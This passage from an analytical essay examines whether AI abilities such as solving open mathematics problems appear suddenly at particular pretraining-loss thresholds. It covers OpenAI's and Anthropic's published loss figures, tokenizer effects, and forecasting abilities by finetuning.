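The four tests may share a threshold for different reasons. Each word problem takes several steps and earns credit only for the final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain the flat stretch in those scores. The researchers did not rescore the word problems with a continuous metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models may have been slow to learn to answer with a letter, as one Olmo model was. However, scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt improved from the start, so the format is probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues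 suggest that the four tests are simply harder.

They also warn that further thresholds might not appear in larger models.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on AI development based partly on loss. He reported the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models, which is their average loss per token, on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. He associated particular values with particular abilities:

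| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Further abilities, not specified |

If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a log-perplexity of 0.76. The 47% figure is no reason to expect that a model would suddenly be able to prove new theorems.

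Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss values, and he does not know what will appear at 0.68–0.70. His forecast is hard to test because almost any new ability in that range would seem to confirm it. Ruan and colleagues had published a curve for each task, so their forecasts were easier to check.

### When open problems began to fall

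For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems as one way to evaluate them. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began after the upgrade to the model at about 0.76, and that solutions appeared one after another in a single discussion thread. The company later released a large batch of results. *AI #189*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, found with an average budget of three hours of computing per problem at OpenAI's "Pro" level.

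The new ability is real and is not limited to OpenAI's models. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Google also produced proofs. It is less clear that mathematical ability itself improved suddenly.

Open problems are an unusual test because the score starts at zero. A problem is open only if no mathematician or earlier model has solved it. If models improved steadily from the level of a good student to beyond that of the best researchers, they would solve no open problems for most of that time, and then begin to solve them as they passed the level of earlier human work.

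A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a modest gain in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long one. A low success rate can also go unnoticed on a small set of problems. Given 30 problems, a model with a 1% chance of solving each would usually solve none, while one with a 10% chance would solve about three.

The number of problems solved by each successive model would show how steep the rise was, provided every model had the same computing time, but Pachocki describes only the situation before and after one upgrade. The 90 solutions are a little more informative, because the other 410 problems on the list show that difficulty still varied widely for the models. If the problems vary enough in difficulty, the number solved should keep growing gradually. Many problems may have been solved in a short period because they all depended on a shared ability,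 such as keeping a long argument free of errors. But OpenAI released many results together, which would make even gradual progress look sudden to outsiders.

### A rapid fall in loss

How fast the loss fell also affects how sudden the onset looks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across the 13 models in those figures, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

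At the earlier rate, a fall in loss from 0.82 to 0.76 would have taken almost three years, and at the later rate it takes less than five months. If mathematical ability rose gradually as loss fell across this range, the rise over time would have looked gradual at the earlier rate but sudden at the later one.

Thirteen models are also too few to locate a threshold precisely, particularly since several have almost the same loss. Each model normally comes from a single large training run, so there is no way to tell how much the onset would vary with the random seed.

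Many other things changed while the loss was falling. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from automated research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, similarly attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing problems that had held back its pretraining for about two years, applying the research it had accumulated in the meantime, and then making several delayed increases in scale within a few months. It presents this account as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact.

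If that is right, the model at 0.76 differed from its predecessors in several ways. The lower loss reflects the combined effect of these changes on predicting code, but any one of them could have improved mathematics more than code, or the reverse. thezvi points out that loss and mathematical ability would also correlate if everything about the models were improving over time.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

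Loss on held-out text also leaves out the training that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this objection in December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures and compared losses with a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of one from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these values:

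| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

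The losses are comparable only within each company. The index scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 were taught through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-4.5 increased the scale of pretraining by another factor of ten, but developers otherwise made little progress in scaling it up and turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and thezvi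 concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training done after pretraining.

Pachocki lists this weakness himself: written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. So lowering the loss is not the only way to improve reasoning. A low loss could still be necessary for solving open problems, if no amount of reward training would have been enough for a model with GPT-4's loss. We can't tell from the published figures, because the models with the lowest losses also had the most recent reward training.

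There is some evidence that pretraining still matters. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through later training in the same batch, and Fable 5.2 had the lower loss and a higher index score, though by only 2 points. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. But the relationship between loss and capability is loose. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, lower than that of Opus 5.5, but its index score of 175.8 was slightly worse. METR also found that capability scores had not accelerated as much as loss had in 2026.

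Pretraining and reward training may also reinforce each other. Better pretraining could raise the initial success rate on hard mathematics just enough to give reward training some successes to build on. The resulting jump in ability would be real, and the lower loss would be part of its cause, but the loss at which it occurred would depend on the reward training. With a better method or more partial credit, the jump would occur at a higher loss.

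An experiment could test this by giving the same reward training to pretrained models with different losses, then varying the amount of that training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that researchers have mostly studied reinforcement learning separately from the pretraining that comes before it.

### What the loss on code measures

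One weakness of the loss figures is that they depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but about 0.95 if it splits the file into 950, even though the predictions are equally good. This difference is larger than the gap in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens on this code, it would hide some real progress between the two models, and the long flat stretch after GPT-4 would be partly an artefact. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer because all three came after the change. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of the whole curve. thezvi doubts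 this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

Microsoft provided the most direct comparison with another laboratory. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the pretrained model MAI-2 Base, about the same as for pretrained GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's evaluation set and tokenizer, so the numbers are comparable. If loss largely determines ability, the two models should perform about equally well after equivalent reward training. A single value above 0.8 can't be used to test whether a threshold lies below it.

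To compare models with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests dividing the total penalty by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. This would remove the tokenizer problem, but laboratories would still need to agree on which text to use. Anthropic's losses, from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its latest internal model, are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so no one can check whether Claude began to solve open problems at the equivalent of 0.76.

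Because the test text is code, a developer could lower the loss by adding more code to the training data, without making the model better at mathematics. Pachocki notes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. He chose the internal codebase because OpenAI now relies on it most.

He also points out that nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain even with the best possible predictions. If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 25% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same change would remove 48%. Equal drops in log-perplexity may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, and small drops near the floor could bring large gains in ability. This could make abilities appear to bunch together at low losses.

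A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to researchers at Google DeepMind, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses it mathematically. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets 90% right with an average loss of 0.55. The second is more confident, giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.4 on two. It gets only 80% right, but its average loss is 0.19. Loss can fall because a model becomes more confident in answers it already got right, which would not help it prove a theorem it had previously got wrong.

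### Bringing an ability out early

Later training can affect a model's abilities, which suggests a way to look for a jump before it happens. A pretrained model may score at chance because it lacks an ability or because the prompt fails to bring it out. Elicitation is the use of prompting or further training to bring out such a latent ability. Du and colleagues acknowledge that training models to follow instructions can improve their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests with a loss threshold of 2.2. That threshold is therefore specific to a particular way of using the models, as well as to their pretraining.

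In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took models that still scored at chance with a few worked examples in the prompt, and trained them further on the task itself. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and with more task data, it appeared in even weaker ones. The researchers varied the amount of data, fitted a curve to this shift, and extrapolated back towards no extra training to estimate how good a model must be to show the ability from the prompt alone.

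They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K and two language tests on which larger open models already scored above chance. In some cases, it correctly predicted when scores would begin to rise for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used for the fit. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues can't do this because it needs scores that have already begun to rise. But a fourfold range would not have covered the gap in Wei and colleagues' Word in Context example, where the largest PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

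Elicitation also complicates any claim about a threshold in loss. If a little further training lets a weaker model succeed at a task, two laboratories with different training methods can see the same ability appear at different losses. However, this success does not prove that the model had the ability before the further training, because the extra examples may have taught part of it, especially if there were many.

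Applying this to open mathematics problems is difficult because a developer can't train a model on solutions that don't exist. The problems solved in 2026 make a retrospective test possible, because models from the GPT-4 period were pretrained before the new proofs existed. A developer could give such a model the latest reward training, with the proofs excluded, and see whether it solves any of the same problems in many attempts. It could also measure the probability that each older model assigns to the steps of a known proof. If those probabilities had risen steadily from one model to the next while the number of solved problems stayed at zero, much of the jump would come from the fact that a proof counts only if every step is right. If they stayed flat and then rose sharply once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, that would be much better evidence that the models themselves had changed suddenly.
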